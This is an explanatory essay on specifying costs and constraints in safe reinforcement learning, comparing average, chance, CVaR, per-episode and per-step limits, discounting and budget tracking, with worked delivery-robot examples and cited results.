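A cost function that counts only collisions gives the agent little to learn from, because collisions are rare. Designers therefore often assign a cost to something that comes before a collision, such as high speed, a short distance or a score for how dangerous the situation looks. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a score between 0 and 1, computed by looking ahead with a learned set of safe motions. Such a score can signal danger well before impact. But a total of 5 might come from five steps at 1 or fifty steps at 0.1, and we can't tell from the score alone how many crashes either would lead to.

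An operator can supply the missing unit by calibrating the cost function against records of past contacts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the records show one contact per 10,000 seconds spent within a metre of someone, and one per million seconds spent between one and three metres away. The operator can then assign a cost of 0.0001 to each second in the inner zone and 0.000001 to each second in the outer one, which makes the total cost an expected number of contacts. One minute in the inner zone adds 0.006, ten times as much as ten minutes in the outer zone.

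These figures come from records of how the robot drove before it was trained against the new cost. After that training, it may stay just outside the one-metre line and drive faster there. The outer zone would then be more dangerous than it was in the records, and the operator would have to measure it again. Seconds near pedestrians, the cost used for the delivery robot so far, are also a proxy until someone calibrates them.

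### What a single total hides

Even in the right units, a total doesn't show how the cost arose. Eckel and colleagues object that it treats rare, severe events like frequent, mild ones. In their example, an agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step in a forbidden zone. Two paths have similar totals, but one includes eight consecutive steps in the zone, while the other never spends more than three steps there at a time.

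They propose a measure of this difference, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest run of costly steps by the length of the episode. They take the highest value in each batch of training episodes and average over batches. In the hardest version of the circle task, two methods each incurred a cost on 11% of all training steps, but in the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for one and 0.50 for the other.

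Whether consecutive costly steps are worse than scattered ones depends on the harm. A motor may burn out if it overheats for eight steps in a row but survive if it cools down in between. For brief contacts with a wall, the spacing may not matter. EMCC also doesn't capture the severity of a single step, so a fatal collision that lasts one step gets a low score. It can also be low for an agent that breaks the limit. In three of the four versions of the task, one method went straight through the forbidden zone, at about 9 costly steps per episode against a limit of 5, and still had the lowest EMCC late in training. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the total.

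If long runs are worse, the designer can write that into the cost. Suppose the first step of a run costs 1, the second 2, and so on. A run of eight steps then costs 36, while the same eight steps split into runs of three, three and two cost 15. The agent's state has to include the length of the current run, because the cost of the next step depends on it.

A total is also misleading if it counts one event twice. The cost in *BAP-SRL* has one part that is 1 on impact and another that grows with the danger beforehand, so that the agent learns before it crashes. This is sensible for training, but if both parts go into one total, a crash after a long approach adds more than an equally bad sudden crash, and a drawn-out near miss may add more than either. The total also has no unit, because it mixes a number of collisions with a measure of danger. It would be clearer to limit collisions separately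 and use the danger part only to guide learning.

OpenAI's Safety Gym gives a separate cost for each type of hazard and a combined cost, which can be either the sum or a single indicator. Some objects carry more than one type of cost, so the sum can count one bump twice. The indicator can never exceed 1 on a step, so a robot already in a hazard zone can knock over a vase without increasing the combined cost.

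In their experiments, Ray and colleagues used the indicator and put one limit on all unsafe interactions "regardless of source". This is good enough for comparing algorithms, but an operator couldn't tell whether a total of 25 meant 25 steps on a dangerous patch of floor or 25 steps in contact with moving objects. Giving each harm its own limit solves this but makes training harder, as Roy and colleagues found with five constraints.

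### Costs learned from people

Some requirements are hard to write down. An experienced driver knows which off-road slopes will tip a vehicle over, but may not be able to state a rule. A designer can try to learn the cost function from the driver's behaviour or judgements instead.

Inverse constraint learning uses expert demonstrations and a known reward to find high-reward behaviour that the expert avoided. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a loop that trains an agent to maximize reward while keeping its learned cost below a threshold, then trains a classifier to distinguish the states the agent visits from those the expert visits. The classifier's output becomes the new cost. It is a score for how unlike the expert the agent looks, not an amount in seconds, dollars or injuries, and the user has to choose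 the threshold.

A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the expert's whole objective from demonstrations. Some papers also call this objective a cost. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) notes that many cost functions can explain the same set of demonstrations, especially a small one.

It is also unclear what the learned constraint marks as unsafe. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) considers a driver who steers through a forest without hitting a tree. A safe driver also avoids any position from which a crash is unavoidable, so the demonstrations can't be used to distinguish hitting a tree from being too late to miss it. The paper proves that an idealised version of the method recovers the larger set, which includes every state where failure is inevitable.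 An indicator built on that set counts the steps spent in those states rather than the number of crashes.

That point also depends on the vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, and one that brakes at 4 needs 50. If neither can steer around the tree, a constraint learned from the first car would treat the second as safe 40 metres away, even though it is already certain to crash.

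#### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons are cheaper to collect than demonstrations. An annotator looks at two episodes, says which is safer and may also label each one safe or unsafe. The same approach produces the cost models that score harmful text from language models. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, explain why the resulting numbers can mislead. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that

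Pr(annotator prefers episode 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are the learned total costs. Only the difference between them matters, so adding 100 to every total changes no prediction. The labels fix the zero point, because safe episodes should score below 0 and unsafe ones above it, and the limit becomes 0. But the labels don't fix how far above 0 a terrible episode should be.

Real units matter because the constraint applies to an average. Suppose nine episodes have a true cost of 15 and the tenth has a cost of 100. The average is 23.5, which exceeds a limit of 20. A learned model could score the nine safe episodes at −1 and the bad one at +1. It would rank and label all ten correctly, but the average score would be −0.8, which is within the learned limit.

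Li and colleagues found errors in this direction in simulation. On a task where a robot moves to a series of goals, with a true cost limit of 20, agents trained with the standard model had an average true cost of 26.97. On a button-pressing task with a limit of 40, they averaged 50.78. The researchers' own method, which requires unsafe episodes to score above a margin instead of just above 0, averaged 18.50 and 37.51. A third method, which learns a yes-or-no cost, erred in the opposite direction. It averaged only 4.26 on the button task, but the agent earned negative reward.

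The simulator had a true cost to compare with the learned one, but a designer who needs to learn the cost usually has no such reference. Li and colleagues partly make up for this by adjusting the margin until the share of episodes that the model classifies as unsafe matches the share that annotators label unsafe. Unlike the learned cost, that share has a real meaning, so it may be a better quantity to report. However, the method assumes that annotators make no mistakes, whereas real annotators do make mistakes and also disagree with each other.

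*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers users who agree on what counts as a cost but accept different amounts of it. It defines their consensus as the most permissive limit, since that is the only one of their limits that everyone dislikes exceeding. If three residents would accept the delivery robot near them for 10, 20 and 60 seconds, the consensus is 60 seconds. That limit describes what they agree on, but it would be a strange one to choose to protect the first resident, who accepts only 10 seconds.

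### Does this only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues give a second reply, besides learned costs, to critics who think that constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost. They suggest that dividing a specification into things to do and things not to do narrows the behaviour a learning algorithm has to search, which should make safety requirements easier to learn. They present this, and their claim that learned costs carry over to new tasks, as conjectures.

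The later evidence is mixed. The result from Qadri and colleagues suggests that a learned constraint could carry over to a new job on the same robot, but not to a robot that moves differently. Li and colleagues show that a learned cost can be too low because the worst episodes are so bad. For hand-written costs, the experiments of Roy and colleagues suggest that setting a limit instead of a penalty is still worthwhile, since it is easier to say how often an agent may touch lava than to guess a penalty that has the same effect.

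The critics are still right that a mistake in the cost function directly affects the agent's behaviour. If the delivery robot's detector recognises pedestrians but not cyclists, the robot may learn to use the cycle lane instead of the pavement, because its measured cost there is zero. The operator would see a total cost well under the limit and find the mistake only in records that don't depend on the detector, such as complaints and injury reports.

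## Choosing whether the limit binds on average, in the worst cases or every time

Even a cost function that counts the right thing in the right unit doesn't specify which trips have to stay within the limit. So far, the delivery robot's limit of 25 has applied to the average cost per trip, so the robot could take route A, which costs 40, half the time. An operator might instead want nine trips in ten, or every trip, to cost no more than 25. The best policy depends on which of these constraints the operator chooses, even though the cost function and the number 25 stay the same.

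*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, compares seven common forms of constraint. This table lists the main ones and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which the comparison leaves out. C is the total cost of a trip and cₜ is the cost of step t. As before, route A earns 100 at a cost of 40, and route B earns 60 at a cost of 10.

| What the limit applies to | Formula | Trips on route A | Average reward |
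|---|---|---|---|
| The average total | E[C] ≤ 25 | 50% | 80 |
| The chance of any contact with a person | Pr(contact at any step) ≤ 0.0025 | 50% | 80 |
| The chance of a high total | Pr(C > 25) ≤ 0.1 | 10% | 64 |
| The average of the worst tenth | CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ 25 | 5% | 62 |
| Every total | Pr(C ≤ 25) = 1 | None | 60 |
| Every step | Pr(cₜ ≤ 2) = 1 for every t | All | 100 |

The second and last rows need extra assumptions about the routes, which come up below.

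### What each form permits

#### The average total

The expected-cost constraint suits quantities for which cheap trips make up for expensive ones, such as a fleet's yearly electricity bill. Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues argue in *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) that an expected total is a reasonable criterion only if we care about behaviour over many runs. If a mission happens only once, there are no later runs to offset a bad result.

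*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy its method selects has an expected cost within the limit. Individual episodes can still exceed the limit, as the paper points out, so "safe with 95% probability" does not mean that 95% of episodes are safe.

#### The chance of a violation

For events that should hardly ever happen, it is natural to limit the probability that an episode contains one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose chance of hitting an obstacle during an episode must stay below a set level. This is a joint chance constraint, where "joint" means that it covers all the steps of the episode together.

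Suppose the delivery robot touches someone once per 10,000 seconds it spends near people. A trip along A, with 40 such seconds, has a chance of contact of about 0.4%, and a trip along B about 0.1%. With a limit of 0.25%, the robot can again choose between the routes by tossing a fair coin. The limit is no stricter than before, because the chance of contact under a mixture of routes is the average of the two chances.

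A limit on the chance of a high total does change the policy. If at most 10% of trips may cost more than 25, the robot can take route A on at most one trip in ten. This kind of limit suits a delivery firm that promises 90% of its vans will return with charge to spare. It ignores the size of an overrun, so the permitted share of trips would be the same if route A cost 4,000. It also gives the robot no reason to limit further costs once a trip has passed 25, since that trip already counts as a violation.

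These limits are harder to compute with. Suppose one policy costs 20 in the first half of every trip and nothing in the second, while another does the reverse. Both always cost 20. A policy that tosses a coin at the start of each half to choose between them also costs 20 on average, but a quarter of its trips cost 40, so blending two acceptable policies has produced one that breaks a 10% chance limit. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) explain that chance limits therefore lack the structure that lets a designer solve an expected-cost problem by linear programming when the transition probabilities are known. They prove that learning under a chance limit need not take prohibitively many samples, but their result assumes a planner that can solve the constrained problem, and they don't claim it would be fast.

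#### The average of the worst cases

CVaR takes the size of an overrun into account. For a share α of episodes,

CVaR_α(C) = the smallest value, over all numbers z, of z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / α

This equals the average cost of the worst share α. If the robot takes route A on 5% of trips, half of its worst tenth of trips cost 40 and half cost 10, so they average 25. With z = 10, the formula also gives 10 + (0.05 × 30) / 0.1 = 25. Taking A any more often would push this average above the limit.

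α sets how cautious the limit is. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst case. A CVaR limit suits harms that vary a lot in severity, such as losses from floods or hours without power. Individual episodes can still exceed d, provided that the worst α share of episodes averages no more than d.

Papers use the name CVaR for more than one quantity. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues) defines its CVaR constraint as E[max(C − d, 0)] ≤ β, which limits the average overrun across all episodes, including those with no overrun. The coin-tossing robot has an average overrun of 7.5, while the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is 40. A designer who copied a limit from one definition to the other would get a very different policy.

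#### Every total

When the limit is the capacity of a tank or battery, or a lifetime cap on a toxic drug, the total must stay within it in every episode. Theorists call this an almost-sure constraint because it must hold with probability 1. Under this constraint, the robot can use only route B.

Wachi, Shen and Sui note that almost-sure constraints usually reduce reward. They do when the cost is seconds near pedestrians, because always taking B earns 60 instead of 80. But if the cost is charge from a battery that holds 25 units, the stricter limit doubles the reward, because the coin-tossing policy leaves the robot stranded on half its trips.

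An almost-sure limit can be met only if some policy always keeps to it. Where components can fail without warning, as in Andriotis and Papakonstantinou's maintenance system, a designer who sets such a limit will find either no solution or one that looks feasible only because the simulator leaves out rare failures.

#### Every step

Speed, torque, pressure and the size of a single dose need a limit at every step. Suppose route A draws one unit of charge a minute for 40 minutes, while route B draws 10 units in total but needs 4 of them in one minute to climb a ramp. If the motor overheats above 2 units a minute, the robot must take route A, and with a large enough battery it earns 100 every time. With a 25-unit battery, neither route is acceptable.

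A policy can meet a limit on the total and still break a limit on each step, or the reverse. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. A policy can also stay just under the step limit for hours and still wear out the motor. If both a high peak and a high total can do damage, the designer needs both limits.

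The step limit can also vary from step to step. Wachi, Shen and Sui give the example of a speed limit that changes during a drive. They also include a form that limits each step's average cost across episodes. This would fit a depot where 1,000 robots charge at once. The grid connection has to carry their combined draw in each hour, so a low draw at midnight can't make up for a peak at six in the evening.

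### Which forms can replace others

A designer may want one form of limit but have software for another. Wachi, Shen and Sui found that most readily available software handles limits on either the average total or the total in every episode, so it helps to know which forms can safely replace others.

They distinguish two relations. One form converts into another if, for any limit in the first, some limit in the second permits exactly the same policies. One form safely approximates another if every policy it permits also satisfies the other, although it may rule out some acceptable policies as well. Their results are:

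| A limit on | Relation | A limit on |
|---|---|---|
| The average number of steps in unsafe states | converts into | the average total, with an indicator cost |
| The average total | converts into | the average cost at each step |
| The total in every episode | converts into | the cost at every step |
| The average number of steps in unsafe states, without discounting | safely approximates | the chance of any unsafe step |

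The second and third conversions are inconvenient because their step limits have to change. If a trip has a limit of 25 and the robot has already accumulated a cost of 10, the next step can add at most 15. That allowance depends on the trip so far, and in the version for averages it depends on the policy. A designer can't set either allowance in advance, though some training methods track the remaining allowance and give it to the agent.

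A fixed limit on each step is a poor substitute for a limit on the total. Dividing 25 by 1,000 steps gives a limit of 0.025 per step, which keeps every total within 25. But if each step near a pedestrian has a cost of 1, the robot may never go near anyone.

A CVaR limit safely approximates both an average limit and a chance limit with the same numbers, meaning that any policy that meets it also meets the other two. If the worst tenth of trips has an average cost of at most 25, the average over all trips can't be higher than 25 either. At most a tenth of trips can cost more than 25, because otherwise every trip in the worst tenth would cost more than 25 and so would their average.

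Average limits and chance limits, by contrast, can't replace each other. The coin-tossing policy meets the average limit but breaks the 10% chance limit, because its cost exceeds 25 on half its trips. A policy with a cost of 1,000 on 5% of trips and zero on the rest meets the chance limit, but its average cost of 50 is over the average limit.

### What an average can guarantee

An average limit does say something about single episodes, and two simple inequalities show how much.

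#### Counting steps to limit the chance of any violation

If N is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, then

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

The chance that at least one step is unsafe can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, which is the sum of each step's chance of being unsafe. The safe approximation in the last row of the table above relies on this bound.

However, the expected number of unsafe steps can overstate the risk. Suppose the robot strays into a cycle lane on one trip in 100 and stays there for ten steps each time. The chance of straying is 1%, but the expected number of unsafe steps per trip is 0.1, ten times as high. An operator who wants a chance of at most 1% and sets a limit of 0.01 on the expected number will reject this policy, although it meets the 1% requirement. If each visit still lasts ten steps, the robot can stray on at most one trip in 1,000 to stay within the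 limit.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) shows that adding up the risks at each step gives the exact chance of any violation if no two violations ever happen in the same run, and overestimates it most if one violation always brings all the others with it. The paper argues that a collision at one step does not usually imply collisions at other steps, in which case a bound of 1% corresponds to a true chance of about 0.99%. That assumption seems right for a vehicle that clips an obstacle and moves on, but not for a robot that gets stuck in a hazard zone.

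The inequality is uninformative when the limit is large. A limit of 25 unsafe steps per trip implies only that the chance of at least one is no more than 25, which is true of any probability. Which constraint is stricter therefore depends on the limit. This may explain why *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the cumulative constraint as the more lenient form, while the survey uses it as a conservative substitute. The 2023 paper also proves bounds showing that limiting the probability directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety.

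A designer can avoid the overstatement by counting only the first violation. Geibel and Wysotzki did this by ending the episode there. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows that adding memory to the state also works. If the state records whether the robot has already strayed, the designer can assign a cost of 1 at the end of any trip on which it did, and the expected cost is then exactly the chance of straying. Mestres and colleagues instead let the constraint depend on the whole trajectory. They used their training method to teach a humanoid robot whole-body skills and a small drone to fly between waypoints without collisions.

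#### Using an average to protect a tank

The second inequality is Markov's. For a cost that is never negative,

Pr(C ≥ K) ≤ E[C] / K

If K is the capacity of a 50-litre fuel tank, this bound allows a van that averages 25 litres a trip to empty its tank on up to half its trips. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of reaching 50 litres using this bound, the operator would have to hold the average to half a litre, or 1% of capacity, which is impractically low.

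The bound can't be tightened if we know only the average. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that some distribution always attains it. Here, a van would attain it by burning 50 litres on one trip in 100 and none on the other 99.

Real fuel use varies much less than that, and knowing the spread gives a much tighter bound. With an average of 25 litres and a standard deviation of 5, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality puts the chance of reaching 50 litres at no more than about 3.8%. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the bound falls to about 1%. But an expected-cost constraint doesn't control the spread, so training could increase it. For a tank, it makes more sense to limit the total on every trip, since the agent can read the gauge.

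### Policies that pass on average and fail in the tail

The bounds describe what could go wrong, but Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured what standard training methods do. They tested five algorithms designed to limit the average cost on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. A robot has to reach goals in two of the tasks and press buttons in the third. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the cost limit is 25. After training, they ran each policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the costs of the worst ten.

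In every reported combination of algorithm and task, the worst tenth averaged between 110 and 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

The paper's title describes one result especially well. On the easiest task, an algorithm called constrained policy optimization (CPO) had an average cost of 19, well under the limit of 25, but its worst tenth averaged 139. Both figures are averages over three training runs. Anyone who checked only the average would have concluded that CPO met the limit. CPO also navigated poorly, with an average reward of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

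Of the nine results in this first comparison, only CPO's met the average limit. The others had average costs between 47 and 87. Most of the table is therefore evidence that training failed to enforce the limit, not that an average limit is the wrong kind. A later comparison in the same paper gives more evidence against average limits. On a task where the robot pushes a box, one standard algorithm had an average cost of only 8, less than a third of the limit, but its worst tenth averaged 76. It also earned almost no reward.

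#### Tightening the limit in navigation

The obvious remedy is to constrain the tail directly, or to penalise cost more. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of methods in 38 training runs on two of the navigation tasks:

- predicting whether a violation lies ahead, and pursuing reward only from states that look safe
- showing the agent how much of its budget remains
- raising the penalty weight in response to the costliest recent episodes, instead of the average
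- predicting the whole range of future costs for each action, and penalising the high end

None of the penalties worked. As the penalty rose, reward fell towards zero, but the average cost in the worst tenth stayed above about 130 on the first task, often increasing, and between 200 and 420 on the button task. The robots stopped doing the tasks but still weren't safe. The paper suggests one explanation: the hazards lie where the robot has to work, so a penalty that discourages entering them also discourages doing the task.

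#### Why the same idea worked for running

The results were very different on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body has to move forward without exceeding a speed threshold. Each step above the threshold adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is again 25. The researchers' own algorithm, which explores optimistically and penalises the worst predicted costs, kept the worst tenth within the limit in every run on three of the tasks. On the fourth, it did so in four of five runs, and the remaining run averaged 28.3.

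The special treatment of the tail did not make the difference. A variant that penalised average cost also passed on both tasks where the researchers tested it, and on one of them it earned more reward than the full algorithm. An ordinary algorithm passed on the same two tasks when they trained it to an average cost of 10 or 5 instead of 25, though with only one run per setting. Holding the average well below the real limit is crude, but where it works it is much simpler than a tail constraint.

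Tetteh and Fleming think the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On one running task, all 200 episodes they examined were within the limit, and the typical reward was high. On the button task, only 7% of episodes were within the limit. On another navigation task, the safe episodes earned almost no reward. Their view is plausible because a runner can always slow down a little, while a robot whose goal lies among hazards may have no safe way to reach it.

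The evidence for that explanation is an association, as they acknowledge. Every task where a method controlled the tail was about running, and every task where none did was about navigation, so any other difference between the two groups could be responsible. They also varied the number of hazards on one navigation task, with a single training run for each number. The average of the worst tenth rose from 40.9 with one hazard to 397.2 with sixteen, and was always above the limit. These methods didn't find a safe and useful policy for the navigation tasks, but one may still exist.

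The run with two hazards illustrates why the choice between a chance limit and CVaR matters. In that run, 94% of episodes stayed within 25, which would satisfy a limit that allows 10% of them to exceed it. But the worst tenth averaged 116.2. An operator who cared only about how often the robot went over would accept this policy, and one who cared how far over it went would not. (Its average reward was slightly below zero, so neither would have much use for it.)

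### Averages that hide a bad scenario

An expected-cost constraint averages over both chance outcomes and the situations in which the agent has to act, so a policy can satisfy it even if all its violations occur in one of those situations.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag et al., 2026) gives a small example with two equally common situations and a 5% limit on violations. A risky plan earns 1.0 but breaks a safety limit 60% of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and breaks a safety limit 10% of the time in the second situation but never in the first. Standing down earns 0.3 and is always safe.

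If the 5% limit applies to the average, the best policy is to use the cautious plan everywhere. This earns an average reward of 0.8 and has a violation rate of exactly 5%, but all the violations happen in the second situation. If every plan has to be within 5% in its own situation, the agent must stand down in the second, and its average reward falls to 0.55. If the limit applies to each situation but the agent may randomise, it can use the cautious plan half the time in the second situation and stand down otherwise, which raises the average reward to 0.675.

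The gap between the average and the worst scenario can grow with the number of scenarios. With five equally common scenarios, a policy could break the rules 25% of the time in one, never in the others, and still average 5%. With twenty, it could break them every time in one scenario, never in the others, and have the same average.

Bagci and colleagues found cases like this when they trained policies to plan air strikes in five scenarios in a commercial wargame simulator. A mission counted as a violation if it lost a crewed aircraft, brought one back with too little fuel or entered closed airspace. Two policies trained to an average limit of 5% had overall violation rates of 3.4% and 3.9% in testing, but all of their violations occurred in one scenario, where their rates were 17.0% and 19.5%.

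This was not the usual outcome. Four algorithms with an average limit, each trained three times, gave 60 combinations of policy and scenario. The measured rate was within 5% in 56 of them when each policy used its most probable plan, and in 45 when the policies drew plans at random, as an expected-cost constraint allows. An average limit allows violations to concentrate in one scenario but doesn't require it, and whether they did varied between training runs.

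The researchers' own method restricts a policy to plans that pass a learned risk check. It stayed within 5% in every scenario and every run, and earned about the same reward as the best of the other constrained methods. It stayed within 5% partly by taking no action. In two scenarios, it found an effective plan without violations in only one of six attempts, although other runs had shown that such a plan existed. The methods with an average limit rarely found one either, so this is a weakness of cautious exploration in general and is not specific to protecting each scenario.

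The designer has to decide which groups of episodes get their own limit. Suppose the delivery robot passes a school on one in twenty trips and spends 300 seconds near children, while on every other trip it spends 10 seconds near people. The average is 24.5 seconds per trip, within the limit of 25. If the operator wants to protect the children, trips past the school need a separate limit. A language model may likewise need a separate limit for a rare kind of prompt.

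## Handling time: horizons, discounting and the budget that remains

So far, a second near a child at the end of a trip has counted as much as a second at the start. Many training algorithms instead discount later costs by a factor γ per step. The designer also has to decide when the count restarts, such as after each trip, day or year. Both choices change what a limit of 25 permits.

### What a discounted total measures

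With γ = 0.99, the weights on 1,000 steps add up to about 100 instead of 1,000. If the delivery robot spends 25 of those steps near people, the discounted total depends heavily on when they happen:

| When the 25 steps happen | Plain total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the trip | 25 | 22.2 |
| Spread evenly | 25 | 2.5 |
| At the end of the trip | 25 | 0.001 |

With discounting, a failure at step 300 that should count as 1 counts as about 0.05, so the discounted total is not a number of seconds, litres or injuries.

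A designer can turn a permitted share of dangerous steps into a discounted limit by multiplying the share by the sum of the discount weights, which reverses the conversion that Roy and colleagues used. In *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), a share of 10% with γ = 0.99 gives a limit of about 10. The conversion assumes that dangerous steps occur evenly throughout the episode, but training can break that assumption because later costs are discounted more heavily. Under a discounted limit of 2.5, the robot could avoid people for 400 steps, stay beside them for the remaining 600 and still comply.

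Discounting also weakens any limit on the chance of failure. Without discounting, a limit of 0.01 on the expected number of unsafe steps keeps the chance of at least one below 1%. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at the end of a 1,000-step trip counts as only 0.00004, so the discounted limit would have to be about 0.0000004 to give the same guarantee. Few training runs could estimate a cost that precisely.

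Researchers often train on discounted costs and then report undiscounted totals. This is reasonable if they convert the limit, but a designer who wants an undiscounted total of at most 25 and enters 25 as the discounted limit allows the robot about 250 evenly spread steps near people.

Researchers usually discount costs because it makes learning easier. Many algorithms estimate future costs by repeatedly updating each estimate from the next one, and discounting keeps errors from building up. On simulated running tasks, *SaFormer* (2023) used a limit of 400 for discounted costs and 4,300 for undiscounted ones. Two competing methods that estimate costs this way became extremely unstable without discounting and broke the limit.

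The designer can still discount costs less than rewards. The standard formulation in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* has a separate discount factor for cost. With a factor of 0.9999, the discounted total for 25 evenly spread steps is about 23.8, which is close enough to 25 for most purposes.

### When later costs should count for less

Discounting makes sense for money, since a payment due next year costs less than the same payment today if the money can earn interest in the meantime. The discount factor has to match the length of a time step. The maintenance study's 0.975 per year corresponds to a plausible interest rate, but at 0.99 per day, a dollar due in a year would count as less than three cents. Discounting doesn't suit a spending cap, because a bill paid in December uses up as much of this year's grant as one paid in January.

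Another good reason to discount costs is that the task may end at any moment. If it has a 1% chance of ending after each step, step t happens with probability 0.99ᵗ, so the discounted total equals the expected total cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a random stopping time of this kind, and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar interpretation of its discounted measure of reaching safety. But such a task lasts about 100 steps on average, and only about one in 23,000 would get past step 1,000, so this is a poor model of a robot whose trips always last 1,000 steps.

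Neither reason for discounting applies to fuel, because a litre burned late in the trip drains the tank as much as a litre burned early.

Nor does either apply to a lifetime dose. If the body clears a drug over time, old doses should count for less, but discounting reduces the weight of later doses instead. A designer can use a decaying total, which keeps a fraction ρ of the previous amount and adds the new dose:

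amount next step = ρ × amount now + new dose

Mguni, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, use this form to track the remaining effect of earlier actions, such as doses of long-acting insulin. It suits cases where harm depends on how much of the drug is still in the body. The plain sum is right when the damage is permanent, as with doxorubicin.

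### Choosing the accounting period

If a limit must hold in every period, lengthening the period usually loosens it. A cap of 25 seconds on every trip rules out the 300-second trip past the school, but a cap of 25,000 seconds on every 1,000 trips, which has the same average, permits 83 such trips if the robot avoids people on the rest.

The length of the period matters even more for a chance of failure, so a claim that a system is "99.9% safe" means little unless the period is given. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the chance of a violation in each short block of steps, then adds these limits to get a bound for the whole run. If the chance is at most 0.1% in each block of ten steps, it is at most 10% over 1,000 steps. Over 10,000 steps the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

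The period can also be fixed or rolling. A fixed period restarts on a set date, as the five-year budgets in the maintenance study did, whereas a rolling one always covers the most recent stretch, such as the last five years. To keep within a fixed limit, an agent has to track only the total so far and the time left. A rolling limit requires more memory, because each amount drops out of the total on its own date.

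#### Radiation limits, which use two periods at once

People who work with radiation have a limit on their dose in a single year and another on their dose over five years. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends at most 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year, averaged over defined periods of five years, with no single year above 50. These figures come from ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*. The millisievert is a unit of dose that allows for how much harm different kinds of radiation do. Japan's Ministry of the Environment states the same limits as totals, 100 mSv in five years and 50 in one. For a worker with yearly doses x₁ to x₅, they are:

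x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ ≤ 100, and xₖ ≤ 50 in every year k

A worker who received 50 mSv every year would stay within the yearly cap but exceed the five-year limit, with a total of 250 mSv. A dose of 60 mSv in one year and 10 mSv in each of the other four would meet the five-year limit but break the yearly cap. Both limits apply to each worker separately, so one worker's low dose can't offset a colleague's high one. Neither limit discounts later years.

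According to the Health Physics Society, the ICRP judged a dose of about 1,000 mSv over a working life to be tolerable, which is 20 mSv a year for 50 years. It added the 50 mSv cap to allow flexibility from year to year. Like the lifetime cap on doxorubicin, this is a limit on risk, although people count the dose as they would a resource.

Whether the period is fixed or rolling matters here too. Suppose a worker receives nothing for three years, 50 mSv in each of the next four, and nothing for three more. If the defined periods are years 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, each contains exactly 100 mSv, so the worker is within the ICRP's limits. But the total for years 4 to 8 is 200 mSv, twice what the five-year limit seems to allow. A directive from the EU (2013) rules this out. It sets the normal limit at 20 mSv in any single year and lets authorities permit up to 50 in special circumstances, provided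 that the average over any five consecutive years is no more than 20.

Employers are also not meant to use up the whole cap. ICRPaedia notes that dose limits alone don't protect people adequately, and many countries also require employers to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. An agent that maximises reward under the cap has no incentive to do this. If a faster inspection exposes the worker to more radiation, the agent will choose it until the dose reaches the cap. The designer can prevent this by keeping the cap and also subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unit of dose.

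In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was proposing to drop the duty to minimise radiation doses but keep the dose caps (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, Associated Press). It would instead require stricter protection as doses approach the limit. The commission's chairman says this removes ambiguity without lowering standards. Viewed as a cost constraint, however, the new rule would reduce the incentive to lower a dose that is already far below the cap.

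### Keeping a hard budget, step by step

Some limits have to hold on every run and concern something the agent can meter, such as battery charge or money. In that case the agent can keep an account of what it has left:

1. Add the remaining budget, b, to the state, starting at b = d.
2. Before each step, block every action that could cost more than b.
3. After the step, subtract the actual cost from b.
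4. Make sure that the agent can always choose an action that costs nothing, such as waiting.

The remaining budget starts at or above zero, and no permitted action can take it below zero, so the agent never exceeds its budget, even early in training. An ordinary learning algorithm can then maximise reward without a separate constraint.

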